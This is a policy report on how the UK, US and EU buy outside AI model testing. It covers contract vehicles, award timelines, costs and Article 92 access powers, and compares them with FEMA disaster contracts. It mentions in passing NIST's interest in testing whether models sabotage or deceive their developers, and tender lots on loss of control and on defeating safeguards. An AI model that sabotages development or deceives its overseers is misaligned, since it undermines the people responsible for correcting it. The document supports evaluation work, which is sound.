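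The Prolific contract applies something like the draw-down idea to one part of AI testing, finding participants. Prolific runs an online platform that recruits people for research. According to DSIT (2025), AISI expected to run about 20 "human uplift" studies, which measure whether a model helps people do a task better than they could without it. These would average 200 participants, each taking part for about four hours. AISI also planned 20 to 40 studies of AI's effects on people, mostly with about 1,000 participants each, though one could involve up to 25,000.

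The uplift studies alone would require about 16,000 hours of participants' time. If AISI spent the full £5 million on 40 to 60 studies, each would cost £83,000 to £125,000 on average. Prolific was to recruit and pay the participants and provide a way to communicate with them. AISI would still have to design each study and analyse the results.

This contract addresses the delay in recruiting participants, which buying specialists' time would not. An institute whose scientists are ready on the first day of access might still need weeks to find 200 suitable people. With Prolific under contract, it can start recruiting once it has decided what the participants should do. A four-hour online task could fit into a short access window, although the notice sets no deadline for supplying participants. AISI would still need volunteers on site for the practical part of a laboratory study.

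### Awards without competition

DSIT has sometimes avoided a competition by arguing that only one supplier could do the work. It did this for the purchase whose title comes closest to model testing. DSIT's *Assisted Model Security Red Teaming with Human Experts* (2024) records a £160,750 contract with Turing Innovations, dated 12 March 2024. Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The notice names DSIT as the buyer and does not mention AISI. It also does not identify the models or specify whether the public could already use them.

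The contract was initially too small to require a notice on Find a Tender, but the parties later changed it, which raised its value above the threshold. A buyer can therefore sometimes get more testing, within limits, by enlarging an existing contract. In October 2025 DSIT used the same technical argument to buy a £63,543 review of AISI's risk assessment methods from SaferAI, a French organisation, according to DSIT's *Justification* (2025).

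A direct award outside any standing agreement can take weeks. AISI hosts the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report, a review of research on advanced AI, and chose the Canadian research institute Mila to deliver the 2025/2026 edition for £720,000. DSIT's *International Resource* (2025), published on 23 April, announced the plan. According to Find Tender's *International Resource*, the decision followed on 19 May and a standstill of eight working days lasted until 29 May. The earliest signing date was 2 June, 40 days after the first notice. Although AISI had no competing bids to assess, the notices and standstill took longer than a 30-day access window.

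Two awards from 2026 moved faster. On 7 January, DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026) named the National Physical Laboratory as the intended host of a centre to help create new tools for testing AI. DSIT made this purchase, not AISI. Find Tender's *Centre for AI Measurement* records a £10.5 million contract signed on 21 January, 14 days after the notice, with work due to start on 1 April.

The other was for AISI. DSIT (2026) describes a short-term contract with Avella Security to continue security and programme support, which needed "immediate continuity". The department published a notice of its plan on 16 June, an award notice on 22 June and the contract details on 6 July. Under the Procurement Act, the contract should have been signed between the last two dates, six to 20 days after the first notice. Avella was already doing the work, so this was probably easier than hiring a new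 evaluator.

More awards from 2026 may still be found. The Smarter Society notice appeared almost a year after the award, and some notices are hard to find by searching for their subject because their titles don't describe it. The Prolific notice is titled "5000000", and the SaferAI notice is titled "Justification".

### The proposed Frontier AI Research Services framework

In January 2025 AISI planned its own framework, which would have suited outside testing much better than the general ones. DSIT's *AI Safety Institute Commercial Framework* (2025) proposed a framework with several suppliers, called "Frontier AI Research Services". Its estimated value was £19.5 million over three years, including any extensions, or an average of £6.5 million a year.

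The department was interested in suppliers of model evaluations, research, testing, computer code, studies with human participants and recruitment of survey participants. The subjects included chemistry and biology, cyber misuse, criminal misuse, persuasion and deception, autonomous systems, and attempts to defeat models' safeguards. The department excluded general AI services, such as deploying or licensing AI systems, because buyers could already get them in several other ways. It evidently thought that specialised research and testing needed a separate arrangement.

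The £230,000 biological study would clearly have fallen within the framework's subject matter. Because the framework was to come under the Procurement Act 2023, AISI could have included a method for direct awards, though it left open in the notice whether it would. The notice proposed no lots, the separate categories that let a buyer approach only the relevant suppliers, so AISI would have needed another way to avoid asking cyber specialists to bid for a biology study.

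DSIT invited suppliers to an online meeting on 6 February 2025 to comment on the proposal, and expected to publish the tender on 1 May. It said it was not obliged to go ahead. A search for the framework's name finds no later tender or award.

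## Two American vehicles for AI testing

CAISI has a framework similar to the specialist one that AISI proposed in January 2025, but much smaller. In August 2025 NIST, which handles CAISI's purchasing, made basic ordering agreements (BOAs) with five organisations for work on the chemical and biological capabilities of AI models. Three years earlier, the Pentagon had made blanket purchase agreements (BPAs) with 79 companies, covering almost any kind of AI testing, and let every federal agency order from them.

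### CAISI's chemical and biological agreements

NIST published its first notice, *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* (2025), on 2 April 2025, when CAISI was still the US AI Safety Institute. According to the notice, the institute was testing frontier models (the most capable ones) before deployment and wanted outside help "on an as needed basis". NIST expected to request quotations about a week later.

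| Date (2025) | Step | Days since first notice |
|---|---|---|
| 2 April | First notice | 0 |
| 22 April | Request for quotations | 20 |
| 29 April to 6 May | Three amendments answering suppliers' questions | 27 to 34 |
| 9 May | First deadline for quotations | 37 |
| 29 May | Fourth amendment | 57 |
| 17 June | New deadline for quotations | 76 |
| 14 August | Award | 134 |
| 18 August | Ordering period begins | 138 |
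| 17 October | First recorded order takes effect | 198 |

The fourth amendment caused the most obvious delay. NIST issued it 20 days after the first deadline, changing both the statement of work and the instructions to bidders. Firms that had already sent quotations presumably had to revise them. After the new deadline, NIST took 58 days to choose.

NIST took 114 days from request to award, less than the median of 179 days that GAO found for new indefinite-delivery contracts at the Defense Department. But the full 134 days is more than four times the longest access period in the June 2026 executive order, so CAISI could not have set up these agreements in response to a particular model.

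The competition could also have ended with no award. NIST warned bidders that it still lacked some approvals under the administration's cost-cutting programme, and that it might cancel the purchase without paying for their work. It is unclear from the notices whether each order needs similar approvals, but if so, obtaining them could take up part of an access window.

According to NIST's award notice, the winners were Battelle Memorial Institute, Deloitte Consulting, Frontier Design Group, SecureBio and Signature Science. Battelle is a large research non-profit, Deloitte is a global consultancy, and SecureBio is a small non-profit that works on preventing pandemics. Signature Science (2025), a scientific consulting firm, advertises laboratory studies of whether a model helps a novice work at an expert's level, which is almost exactly the $300,000 study used as an example earlier.

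NIST treated the services as commercial and ran the competition under simplified procedures. If the contracting officer treats an order as commercial too, CAISI can ask the holders for quotations under the lighter rules, even for the $360,000 version of the study.

### The first order and what it bought

Federal Compass' *AI Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities BOA*, an undated page in a commercial contract database, lists one order under SecureBio's agreement. The order was worth $331,800 and took effect on 17 October, 64 days after the award. The database does not show whether the other four holders had a chance to quote, and its figures for SecureBio do not cover any orders NIST may have placed with those holders.

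The 64 days are a poor measure of ordering speed because the date when CAISI first asked for the work is not public. Officials may have spent two months negotiating, or they may have had nothing to order until October and then finished in a week. The notices also set no deadline for a holder to answer a request. Any such deadline would be in the request for quotations, which NIST attached as a separate document, according to the file list in GovSignals' *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities*.

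The SecureBio order more likely paid for a benchmark (a reusable set of test questions or tasks) than for a test of one new model. The title of the agreements refers to developing evaluations and benchmarks, and Signature Science described its own agreement in the same way. No public description of the SecureBio order connects it to a model or a release date. But the wording is loose enough to allow both kinds of work. NIST asked for organisations to "provide or develop resources" for assessing models, and Signature Science expected CAISI to draw on industry expertise for testing before deployment.

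The budget also suits benchmarks better than laboratory studies. NIST gives $3 million as the "total agreement ceiling", which probably means a single limit shared by all five holders, although Federal Compass assigns the whole sum to SecureBio's agreement. A shared $3 million would pay for nine orders the size of SecureBio's, or fewer than two a year if the agreements run for five years. CAISI has access to the models of five leading developers, so it could not buy a laboratory study for every important release. With nine good benchmarks, it could test many more releases, because its own staff could run them on each new model without placing an order.

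The first ordering period ended on 17 August 2026. NIST had four one-year options to extend it, which together would allow orders until August 2030, but it is unclear whether NIST used the first. If it did not, CAISI now needs another way to hire the same evaluators.

### Cyber tests under an existing contract

For cyber evaluations, NIST used an existing group of IDIQ contracts for cybersecurity and privacy support instead of setting up a new vehicle. In August 2025, it used one of these contracts to order evaluation tasks for frontier models from Analygence, a small business. HigherGov's database entry for the order, *1333ND24DNB770002-1333ND25FNB100145*, lists a maximum of $2.1 million for a year's work, about 70% of what CAISI may spend over up to five years under the chemical and biological agreements.

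The link to CAISI is fairly safe to infer, although the entry does not name it. NIST's internal reference for the cyber order comes two places after the one for the chemical and biological agreements. OrangeSlices AI's *NIST Sources Sought* also summarises an earlier NIST inquiry about the same kind of work. NIST wanted contractors to build realistic hacking tasks that a computer could score, and to record how long human experts took to complete them. The skills of interest included finding flaws in real software and writing code to exploit them.

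NIST reserved the order for small businesses and received two bids. Starbridge, another contract database, lists 26 August as the effective date, and work was due to begin six days later, on 1 September. As with SecureBio's order, the date when NIST first approached the contract holders is missing.

The Analygence order pays by the hour, and HigherGov estimates that it supports about 13 full-time staff. A team of that size, already under contract and familiar with CAISI's methods, could help test new models as they arrive. Officials would first have to check that an order for developing tests also covers running them. They would also need more funding, because NIST initially committed only $814,000 of the $2.1 million.

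CAISI could not easily repeat this for biology, because a laboratory study would probably be outside the scope of a contract for cybersecurity and privacy support. For subjects closer to ordinary government work, however, using an existing contract can save the months it takes to set up a new one.

### Inquiries about software, data and hosting

NIST has also asked companies about three other services through "sources sought" notices, which invite them to describe what they can do without committing the agency to anything. On 5 March 2025 it asked who could build evaluations of models' skill at software engineering and AI research, with replies due in ten days. It wanted to measure whether models could design and run experiments, manage the training of other models, or interfere with the development process through sabotage and deception (NIST, 2025).

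No separate competition for that work seems to have followed. According to the inquiry, NIST will consider a bid only if the supplier has an active registration in SAM.gov, the government's contracting system, and registration can take several weeks. A specialist evaluation group that has never registered could miss a whole access window because of this delay alone, even if the order is simple.

In September 2025, NIST opened a broader inquiry about test data that again included software engineering and AI research. Its *Sources Sought Notice for Dataset Generation, Annotation, and Translation for AI systems* (2025) described a contract under which each task order would specify a dataset's subject, size and quality. Contractors would also label data and translate between any two of 19 languages, including Mandarin and Yoruba. Washington Technology's *NIST seeks contractors to build AI testing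 datasets* (2025) reported that the contract was at an early stage of development.

NIST's labelling list included the analysis of "agent transcripts", the step-by-step records of what a model did during a task, and contractors who can do this would be valuable during an access window. CAISI can prepare test questions and translations months ahead, but the transcripts don't exist until it has run the tests. A few hundred long ones could keep a small team busy for days, so an on-call group of expert readers might shorten the work more than extra test builders would.

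But NIST asked for suppliers that could provide all three services. Few biosecurity or cyber specialists also translate Swahili, so a contract on those terms would probably go to a large data company, with the specialists as subcontractors. NIST also asked suppliers how to make the purchase more competitive, so officials may have separated the services later.

The third inquiry concerned hosting open-weight models, whose developers publish the files needed to run them. The supplier would run the models on its computers so that CAISI could send them questions. NIST's *AI Model Hosting and Inference* (2026), published on 24 February, would require the supplier to support a newly released model "within the first few business days". Few other CAISI notices state how fast the supplier must be. CAISI also wanted to increase its use rapidly without reserving all the capacity in advance, so the supplier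 would bear much of the cost of keeping computers ready.

NIST revised the inquiry in March and extended the deadline to 16 March. Its second notice required all equipment and data to stay in the United States. It also added requirements for government security controls, direct access to the processors, and access to the model without the formatting that normally surrounds a user's message. These terms would exclude some of the cheaper hosting companies, but they give testers more control over how they query a model.

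NIST planned to request quotations by the end of March and make an award by the end of June 2026. Neither the request nor an award seems to have appeared publicly. According to NIST, CAISI nevertheless assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, so it evidently had some way of running such models. The hosting service would have been of little use for pre-release access, because developers normally keep unreleased models on computers they control or have approved.

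### The Pentagon's 79 agreements

On 11 February 2021, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), then the Pentagon's main AI office, asked for offers to provide AI test and evaluation services. It expected to award 15 to 25 blanket purchase agreements (BPAs) by July, worth up to about $249.5 million in total, according to Edwards (2021). Nextgov's *JAIC Seeks Test and Evaluation Services for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reported that the agreements would support "the entire U.S. government". Jane Pinelis, who led testing at JAIC, argued that one way to get new technology to soldiers was to give its makers ready access to funding and a contract.

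The ordering period began on 27 January 2022, 350 days after the request and about six months behind plan. By then there were 79 holders, compared with the expected 15 to 25. JAIC counted 44 small businesses and 35 large ones, and presented this as an increase in competition. It described $15 million as each agreement's ceiling, as did Pomerleau in the defence publication C4ISRNET. But CDAO's *Test and Evaluation Services Blanket Purchase Agreement Ordering Guide* (2022), from the office that absorbed JAIC, applies the $15 million limit to each order. The $300,000 study would be well below the limit on either reading.

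CAISI could use these agreements without paying a fee. It would first send CDAO a draft order form and work statement. CDAO would then check whether the job was within scope, and it promises outside agencies an answer in four to five business days. After that, CAISI's contracting officer would send the request to all 79 companies, as the guide requires for any order above $3,500.

The companies have agreed to only some of the terms in advance. The agreements list the types of specialist a company may supply, but the officer settles prices for each order. If a study needed a specialist not on the list, such as a laboratory supervisor, only the Army contracting officer in charge of the agreements could add that type.

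CAISI might still be fairly quick if it had a work statement prepared. Suppose it applied for the scope check on the Monday access opened and got an answer the following Monday, day 7. If it allowed three working days for offers and assessed them in one, it could sign on Friday, day 11. That would meet the 14-day test, but only if few companies replied. If CDAO approved a template before any model arrived, CAISI might save the first week.

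CDAO's own estimate is much less ambitious. Its leaflet *Test and Evaluation Services* lists speed among the advantages of the agreements and gives an expected time of "less than 90 days" from start to finish. An order that took close to 90 days would take nearly three times as long as the 30-day test allows, and CDAO's later guide for hiring AI specialists allows only 58 days for the equivalent steps.

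### Orders and fit with frontier models

Actual order times are unavailable because agencies appear to have placed few orders, if any. HigherGov's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) Test And Evaluation (T&E)* shows no money committed through any of the agreements. The entry lists the ordering period as 65% complete, so the figure dates from about April 2025, more than three years after ordering began. HigherGov's *W52P1J22A0073*, the entry for the data company Scale AI's agreement, also shows no orders.

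Commercial databases could have missed some orders, because they depend on agencies recording each one under the right agreement. Agencies could also have placed orders since April 2025. CDAO should have a better count, because under its guide outside agencies are supposed to report each award to it within five business days. Still, unrecorded orders are unlikely to account for much of a $249.5 million programme. Agencies can order until 26 January 2027, and the guide provides for a review in the final year to decide on renewal.

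On paper, the vehicle's scope includes frontier models. One of its five service lines is the use of AI tools and services to test "AI models and software", and the leaflet also offers test data, analysis of model outputs and independent verification. An order for hacking tasks would probably be within scope. A laboratory study of novices is more doubtful. It might count as testing of "human factors", but the leaflet lists that category alongside user acceptance, which concerns whether people can and will use a system as its buyer intended.

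The Pentagon wrote the scope in early 2021, mainly for military systems, before general-purpose chatbots were in wide use. Testing a program that identifies vehicles in drone footage involves checking its accuracy on known images, whereas testing a frontier model for dangerous capabilities means finding out what it can do when a skilled person tries hard to get the most out of it. Some methods apply to both, especially software for running tests and recording results, but a company can be very good at the first kind of testing and have little experience of the second.

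The holders of the Pentagon's agreements reflect the original purpose. Sweetspot's *CDAO AI Test and Evaluation (T&E) Blanket Purchase Agreement* lists Boeing, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and many other defence contractors, along with general consultancies. Exceptions include Scale AI, which builds evaluations of large language models. Noblis' *Test & Evaluation (T&E) for the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC)* lists Calypso AI, an AI security specialist, as a member of Noblis' team. Neither Analygence nor any of the five organisations that CAISI chose for chemical and biological work is on Sweetspot's list, so CAISI could hire them through the Pentagon's agreements only as subcontractors.

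### Five holders or 79

The table compares the two vehicles, which differ in much more than the number of suppliers.

| | CAISI's BOAs | Pentagon's BPAs |
|---|---|---|
| Holders | 5 | 79 |
| Subject | Chemical and biological capabilities | AI testing in general |
| Set-up time | 134 days from first notice | 350 days from request for offers |
| Combined ceiling | $3 million | $249.5 million |
| Intended users | CAISI | All federal agencies |
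| End of ordering | August 2026, or as late as August 2030 with extensions | January 2027, unless renewed |
| Recorded orders | One, for $331,800, effective October 2025 | None by about April 2025 |

CAISI set up its agreements for work it already wanted, whereas JAIC set up most of its capacity for other offices, which had their own budgets and contracts and no obligation to use it. That difference could explain the order counts even if both pools had been the same size, so the Pentagon's pool did not necessarily fail because it was too large.

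The number of holders affects how attractive an order is to evaluators. If five holders have equal chances of winning the $300,000 study, each can expect an average of $60,000 in revenue. With 79 holders, the average falls to about $3,800, possibly less than the cost of preparing an offer. Most of the 79 would sensibly ignore the request, and none would keep a specialist free in the hope of winning. The officer would not know in advance which few would reply.

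A request to 79 companies is also hard to keep confidential. Even without naming the developer, it could reveal that a new model was coming and which risks worried the government. One of the Pentagon's holders, IBM, develops AI models itself. A developer might be willing to let five vetted organisations know about its unreleased model, but not 79.

But a small pool can run out of available evaluators. Signature Science and similar firms also work for AI developers, so some holders may have a conflict of interest, and some will be busy. If each of five holders has an even chance of being free and without a conflict, CAISI will find none available about 3% of the time. If only two of the five can run the required laboratory study, the figure rises to 25%. These estimates may be too low because they assume that each holder's availability is independent of the others', and a developer may hire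 several of them at once for a major release.

A small pool may also become outdated. HigherGov's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Test and Evaluation Blanket Purchase* (2021) notes that the Pentagon's agreements have procedures for adding and removing companies. CAISI's notices mention no way for a sixth evaluator to join before 2030, although NIST can still buy from evaluators outside the agreements. A larger pool is also more likely to include a small firm with the best test for a risk that nobody anticipated when the agreements began.

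For orders at short notice, a buyer's choice depends on how many holders can do the particular job, so CAISI's five probably offer more choice for a biological study than the Pentagon's 79. A larger pool could work as well if the buyer divided it by specialism and sent each request only to the relevant group. If CAISI had four or five laboratories in a biology group, each with an even chance of being available, it would find at least one about 95% of the time.

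## The European Commission's testing contracts

CAISI and AISI can test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, can demand access under the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The Commission's AI Office enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, and has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026. By then it had contracted outside evaluators through a 2025 tender called "Technical Assistance for AI Safety" (EC-CNECT/2025/OP/0032).

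### Six lots

The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, divides the work into six lots. Five lots each cover one type of risk and require broadly the same services. The contractor holds workshops with the AI Office to work out how a model could cause harm and what level of capability should raise concern. It then builds tests that stay private to the Commission, fits existing public tests into the same scheme, writes a standard procedure for assessing the results, and briefs officials regularly on new developments. It also provides "ad hoc and on demand services for complex evaluations", such as red teaming and uplift studies. The sixth lot covers software, cloud support and methods for testing models that act as agents.

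The values in the table come from *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* (SamuelK, 2025), a post by an employee of a company that helps bidders. They add up to €9.08 million, which matches the total in the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. The July listing on the Romanian tender site licitatia.ro, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), gives an estimate of €9.33 million. A dash marks a detail that does not seem to be public.

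| Lot | Subject | Value | Lead contractor | Win announced | Term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk | €1.8m | FAR.AI | 2 Feb 2026 | Three years |
| 2 | Cyber offence | €2m | – | – | – |
| 3 | Loss of control | €1.8m | – | – | – |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation | €1.2m | – | – | – |
| 5 | Sociotechnical risk, such as discrimination | €1.2m | Technopolis Group | 6 Feb 2026 | January 2026 to end of 2028 |
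| 6 | Agentic evaluation interface | €1.08m | – | – | – |

These sums would pay for few large studies. Lot 1 comes to €600,000 a year, which has to cover four kinds of weapon and all the services above. The three-week biological study from the earlier examples would cost about €260,000. If the AI Office spent half of Lot 1 on such studies, it could order three in three years.

The AI Office can run many of the computer-based tests itself. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that the office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of whom have technical backgrounds. Once they have the private tests from the first five lots and the interface from the sixth, these staff could start testing a new model without placing an order, much as AISI can with the tests it owns.

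### From announcement to first meeting

The purchase became public on 2 May 2025, when MLex reported it in *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025). The call for bids followed on 10 July. *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (Werner, 2025) gives the deadline for bids as 25 August and says the money comes from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology.

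The award and signature dates for the individual lots do not seem to be public, but the winners' announcements narrow them down. Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission's AI Office* (2026) records a first meeting in January 2026, between 129 and 159 days after bidding closed, so the Commission had presumably signed the Lot 5 contract by then. FAR.AI, a non-profit AI safety research group, announced its win 276 days after the MLex report. CAISI took 134 days, less than half as long, for its chemical and biological agreements. The Commission's slower pace probably did little damage, because its powers to demand access began only in August.

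SamuelK complained during the bidding that AI tenders worth millions usually went to the same consultants, who knew the paperwork but not the subject. He advised organisations with fewer than 15 people to bid with a partner. Lot 1 turned out better than he feared. FAR.AI's *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) names SecureBio and SaferAI as the other consortium members. The subcontractors are GovAI for threat modelling, Nemesys Insights for weapons expertise, and Equistamp for test engineering. FAR.AI will also do red teaming as a subcontractor on Lot 4, though it does not name the lead contractor.

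Lot 5 went to a more conventional bidder, Technopolis Group, a policy research consultancy that had already helped the AI Office prepare its code of practice for general-purpose AI. Technopolis's partners include the Dutch research organisation TNO, the non-profit Algorithm Audit, and academics from Leiden and Oxford.

### Three ways to order under an EU framework

EU bodies that buy through framework agreements place orders, which they call specific contracts, in one of three ways, much as under the British rules of 2015, which implemented EU law. With one supplier, the two sides sign the order directly, but the buyer has no substitute if the supplier is busy or has a conflict of interest. With several suppliers, the buyer either offers each order down a ranked list until one accepts or holds a mini-competition. A single purchase may use both methods. For example, the European Central Bank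 will normally place orders by ranking for Lots 1 to 11 of one set of frameworks and by mini-competition for Lot 12 (ECB, 2026).

Ordering is fastest with a single supplier. A ranked list is equally fast if the first supplier accepts, but each refusal adds a delay. Suppose a buyer has three ranked evaluators and gives each two working days to answer. If it asks the first on a Monday and the first two refuse, the third answers on Tuesday of the following week, eight days after the first request. A quick competition, with five working days for offers and two for assessing them, would take nine days. So a ranked list loses most of its speed advantage when evaluators are often unavailable.

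Large competitions take far longer. The Commission launched one for cloud services in October 2025 under a dynamic purchasing system. According to European Interest's *European providers win €180 million tender for sovereign cloud solutions*, the Commission took until about April 2026 to choose four providers for a purchase of up to €180 million over six years. A small testing order should go much faster, but admitting suppliers in advance doesn't guarantee a quick competition.

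### What the AI Office can request

The tender notice does not specify whether the six lots are framework contracts or ordinary service contracts, and it sets no response times. The type of contract affects how quickly an evaluation could begin. Under a framework, each evaluation would need its own signed order. Under an ordinary service contract, the Commission may already have bought a certain amount of on-demand work, which an official could then request without signing anything new.

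The announced terms look more like those of ordinary service contracts than of frameworks. The lots have a defined list of products, and Technopolis describes its lot as a "study" with a fixed end date. But on-demand work is also typical of frameworks, and the Commission could have combined the two by setting a fixed price for the workshops and tools and ordering evaluations separately.

On either reading, the AI Office can probably call on a contractor to test a particular model. Red teaming and uplift studies both require a model to test, and FAR.AI expects to provide assessments of frontier models as well as threat models and benchmarks. Technopolis will carry out evaluations "as required". How soon either contractor must start is unknown, so these contracts can't be shown to meet the five-day or 14-day test.

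If each lot has only one winner, as the announcements for Lots 1 and 5 suggest, the AI Office does not have to choose a supplier when a model arrives. A consortium also provides some of the resilience of a ranked list, because the lead can pass work to another member, but this resilience is limited for specialist work. SecureBio is to supply ready-made biological tests, including its Virology Capabilities Test, build new ones, and compare models' results with those of human experts (SecureBio, 2026). It also holds one of CAISI's agreements, so a major release could bring requests from both CAISI and the AI Office in the same week.

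### Article 92 and outside experts

The contracts let the Commission pay evaluators, but its right to give them access to a developer's systems comes from Article 92 of the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether the developer is complying with the Act, if the information it has already requested is insufficient. It may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms from the most capable models, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. In both cases it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

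The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation on its behalf. The procedure is in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. There are three routes:

- The Commission can publish a call for expressions of interest and draw up a standing list of experts, from which it may later choose without a further selection procedure.
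- It can directly appoint members of the scientific panel.
- It can appoint experts through a procurement procedure under the EU's financial rules.

The third route is probably the one that applies to the 2025 tender. FAR.AI and Technopolis won their contracts through a procurement procedure, so the Commission could probably appoint them without another competition, although the tender took place before the regulation existed. The Commission might not need to appoint them if the contractors only built the tests and its own staff ran them on the model.

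The standing list could be a faster way to appoint a specialist outside the six lots, because the Commission would select experts in advance, as it does with a framework. The regulation permits such a list but does not require one. Whichever route it uses, the Commission must check an expert's security procedures and independence from developers before the appointment. A developer can object to an expert, but the regulation does not require the evaluation to stop while the Commission considers the objection.

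### How a right of access changes the timing

Under Article 92, the Commission sets the deadline for the developer to provide access, and the developer risks a fine if it refuses. The Commission can therefore arrange the testers first.

Suppose the AI Office wants to test a model already on the market and its contractor needs ten days to assemble a team. If voluntary access started without warning, the contractor would lose the first ten days of it. Under Article 92, the office could place the order on 1 March and require access by 11 March, when the team would be ready. A slow ordering procedure would then delay the test but not shorten it.

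The access may also be better. The regulation lets the Commission ask for as much access as the developer's own employees have, or more, including access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and source code. The decision can set a minimum connection speed, and the Commission can require the developer to switch off logging that would reveal the tests. But the developer may ask for more time, and if the Commission agrees, the contractor has to wait.

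The power is much less useful for evaluating a model before release. Article 92 does not entitle the AI Office to routinely evaluate every new model. The office can evaluate a model on compliance grounds only after a request for information, which could take weeks by itself. Consulting the Board may also take time. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Board met on 18 November and expects to meet again in early March, more than 100 days later. Article 92 does not require the consultation to take place at a meeting, so the office could presumably write to members instead, but an official with a two-week window would want to settle that beforehand.

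Article 92 also leaves unclear whether the Commission can demand access to a model that the developer has not yet put on the EU market. The regulation does allow urgent interim measures to keep a model off the market if there is a risk of serious damage and the Commission finds an apparent infringement. So the Commission evidently expects that it may sometimes have to act before release, but it may still depend on the developer to learn about the model in time.

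A test finished after a model's release is more useful in Europe than it would be under a purely voluntary system, because Article 93 lets the Commission ask a developer to reduce a risk or restrict a model that is already available. But people may misuse the model before the Commission acts, and a developer that has published the weights cannot recall the copies. For such models, the AI Office needs testers as quickly as AISI does.

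### Enforcement in 2026

No order under the six lots to test a particular model, and no evaluation under Article 92, appears to have become public by early December 2026. The AI Office could have kept either confidential. It could also have asked contractors to test released models through ordinary public access, for which it would not need Article 92.

The public steps so far have been requests for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first ones to 24 August, three weeks after the enforcement powers began. The AI Office also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. Uuk reports in a newsletter that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November for more details of recent safety incidents, and that several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers signed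 an open letter urging the EU to follow its information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines. The signatories, who follow enforcement closely, evidently did not think that evaluations had begun.

The AI Office is still working out what it wants from outside evaluators. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October, proposes a way to score evaluators' qualifications and independence. It came out of a July workshop with experts from 19 organisations and concerns evaluators whose work developers use to meet their own duties under the Act.

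Another workshop, planned for January 2027, could matter more for how soon testing can start. The European Commission's *Call for participants* invites proposals on "embedded evaluations", in which outside evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's internal models, staff and documents over an extended period. The Commission is asking whether that access should be continuous, periodic or for a fixed term. An evaluator with continuous access would already have accounts and clearances when the developer finished a new model, and might not need a separate order to test it.

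## Evidence from disaster and cyber emergency contracts

Very few public AI testing orders include the dates needed to tell how quickly the buyer placed them. Disaster agencies have used standing contracts for much longer, and auditors have examined how these performed when several emergencies happened at once. The record is especially full for the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which coordinates the US government's disaster response. Cyber incident response is a smaller field, but it needs people more like those who test AI models.

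### What FEMA arranged and bought

In 2006, after the poor response to Hurricane Katrina, Congress required FEMA to set up "advance contracts" for things it would need quickly after a disaster. By June 2018, FEMA had them for 56 types of goods and services, according to GAO's *2017 Disaster Contracting* (2018). Most were indefinite-delivery contracts, a category that includes IDIQ contracts. The Army Corps of Engineers had its own advance contracts for debris removal, temporary roofing and temporary power.

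After Hurricanes Harvey, Irma and Maria and the California wildfires in 2017, the two agencies committed about $4.5 billion through these contracts by the end of May 2018. They committed $3.8 billion for the hurricanes, or 46% of all federal contract spending on those storms, and $667 million for the wildfires, or 86% of the wildfire contract spending the two agencies identified. Services such as debris removal and engineering, rather than goods, made up 86% of the $4.5 billion.

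Even so, officials had to buy a great deal under pressure. GAO's *2017 Disaster Contracting* (2019) found that federal agencies awarded at least $5 billion in contracts after the same disasters struck.

### How quickly FEMA placed orders

Order dates are harder to find than sums, but they can be estimated for two Hurricane Helene orders. HigherGov lists one for emergency medical support, initially worth $32.3 million, and another for a 350-bed camp for responders, initially worth $93.6 million. Helene reached Florida on 26 September 2024, and both order numbers belong to the financial year that ended on 30 September. FEMA therefore seems to have placed the orders within four days of landfall, under contracts from earlier years. That would meet the five-day test, with each order worth more than 100 times as much as the $300,000 biological study.

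FEMA had some warning because forecasters had been tracking the storm. A developer that announced access a few days ahead would give an institute similar warning. The database entries also don't show when the medical staff or beds arrived.

FEMA placed its orders before it knew exactly how much it needed, then adjusted them. It extended the medical order's end date from 2 October to 21 October, which raised the order's value by only 5%. The camp order grew to $172.9 million even though FEMA brought its end date forward by three months. An AI institute could likewise order a first week of testing and extend it once its scientists had seen what the model could do. The extension would have to stay within the contract's scope, and the institute would need money for it.

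There is less evidence that advance contracts get work started sooner. Officials in one community told GAO that debris removal began within 48 hours of a major disaster because they already had a contract. GAO's *Disaster Contracting* (2026) found that six of 16 selected state, local and tribal governments had advance contracts for debris, and that officials saw speed as one of the benefits. These are officials' impressions, not measured comparisons with places that had no contract. FEMA's files would not settle the question either, because GAO's review of 15 contracts from the Kentucky floods, Hurricane Ian and the Maui wildfires found that FEMA did not always record whether a contractor had worked within the agreed time.

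### Contracts that officers did not use

In September 2015, GAO's *Disaster Contracting* reported that contracting officers in three FEMA regions did not know about the information on advance contracts or how to use the contracts. They learned of the list of these contracts only when someone told them to use it for items such as fuel and translation. One officer had tried to set up his own fuel contract, unaware that headquarters already had one.

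FEMA agreed to improve its guidance, and GAO later marked that recommendation as implemented. But in 2018 GAO compared FEMA's main list with its training material and found 58 contracts that appeared only on the list and 26 only in the training material. Some officers relied on the list and others on the training material.

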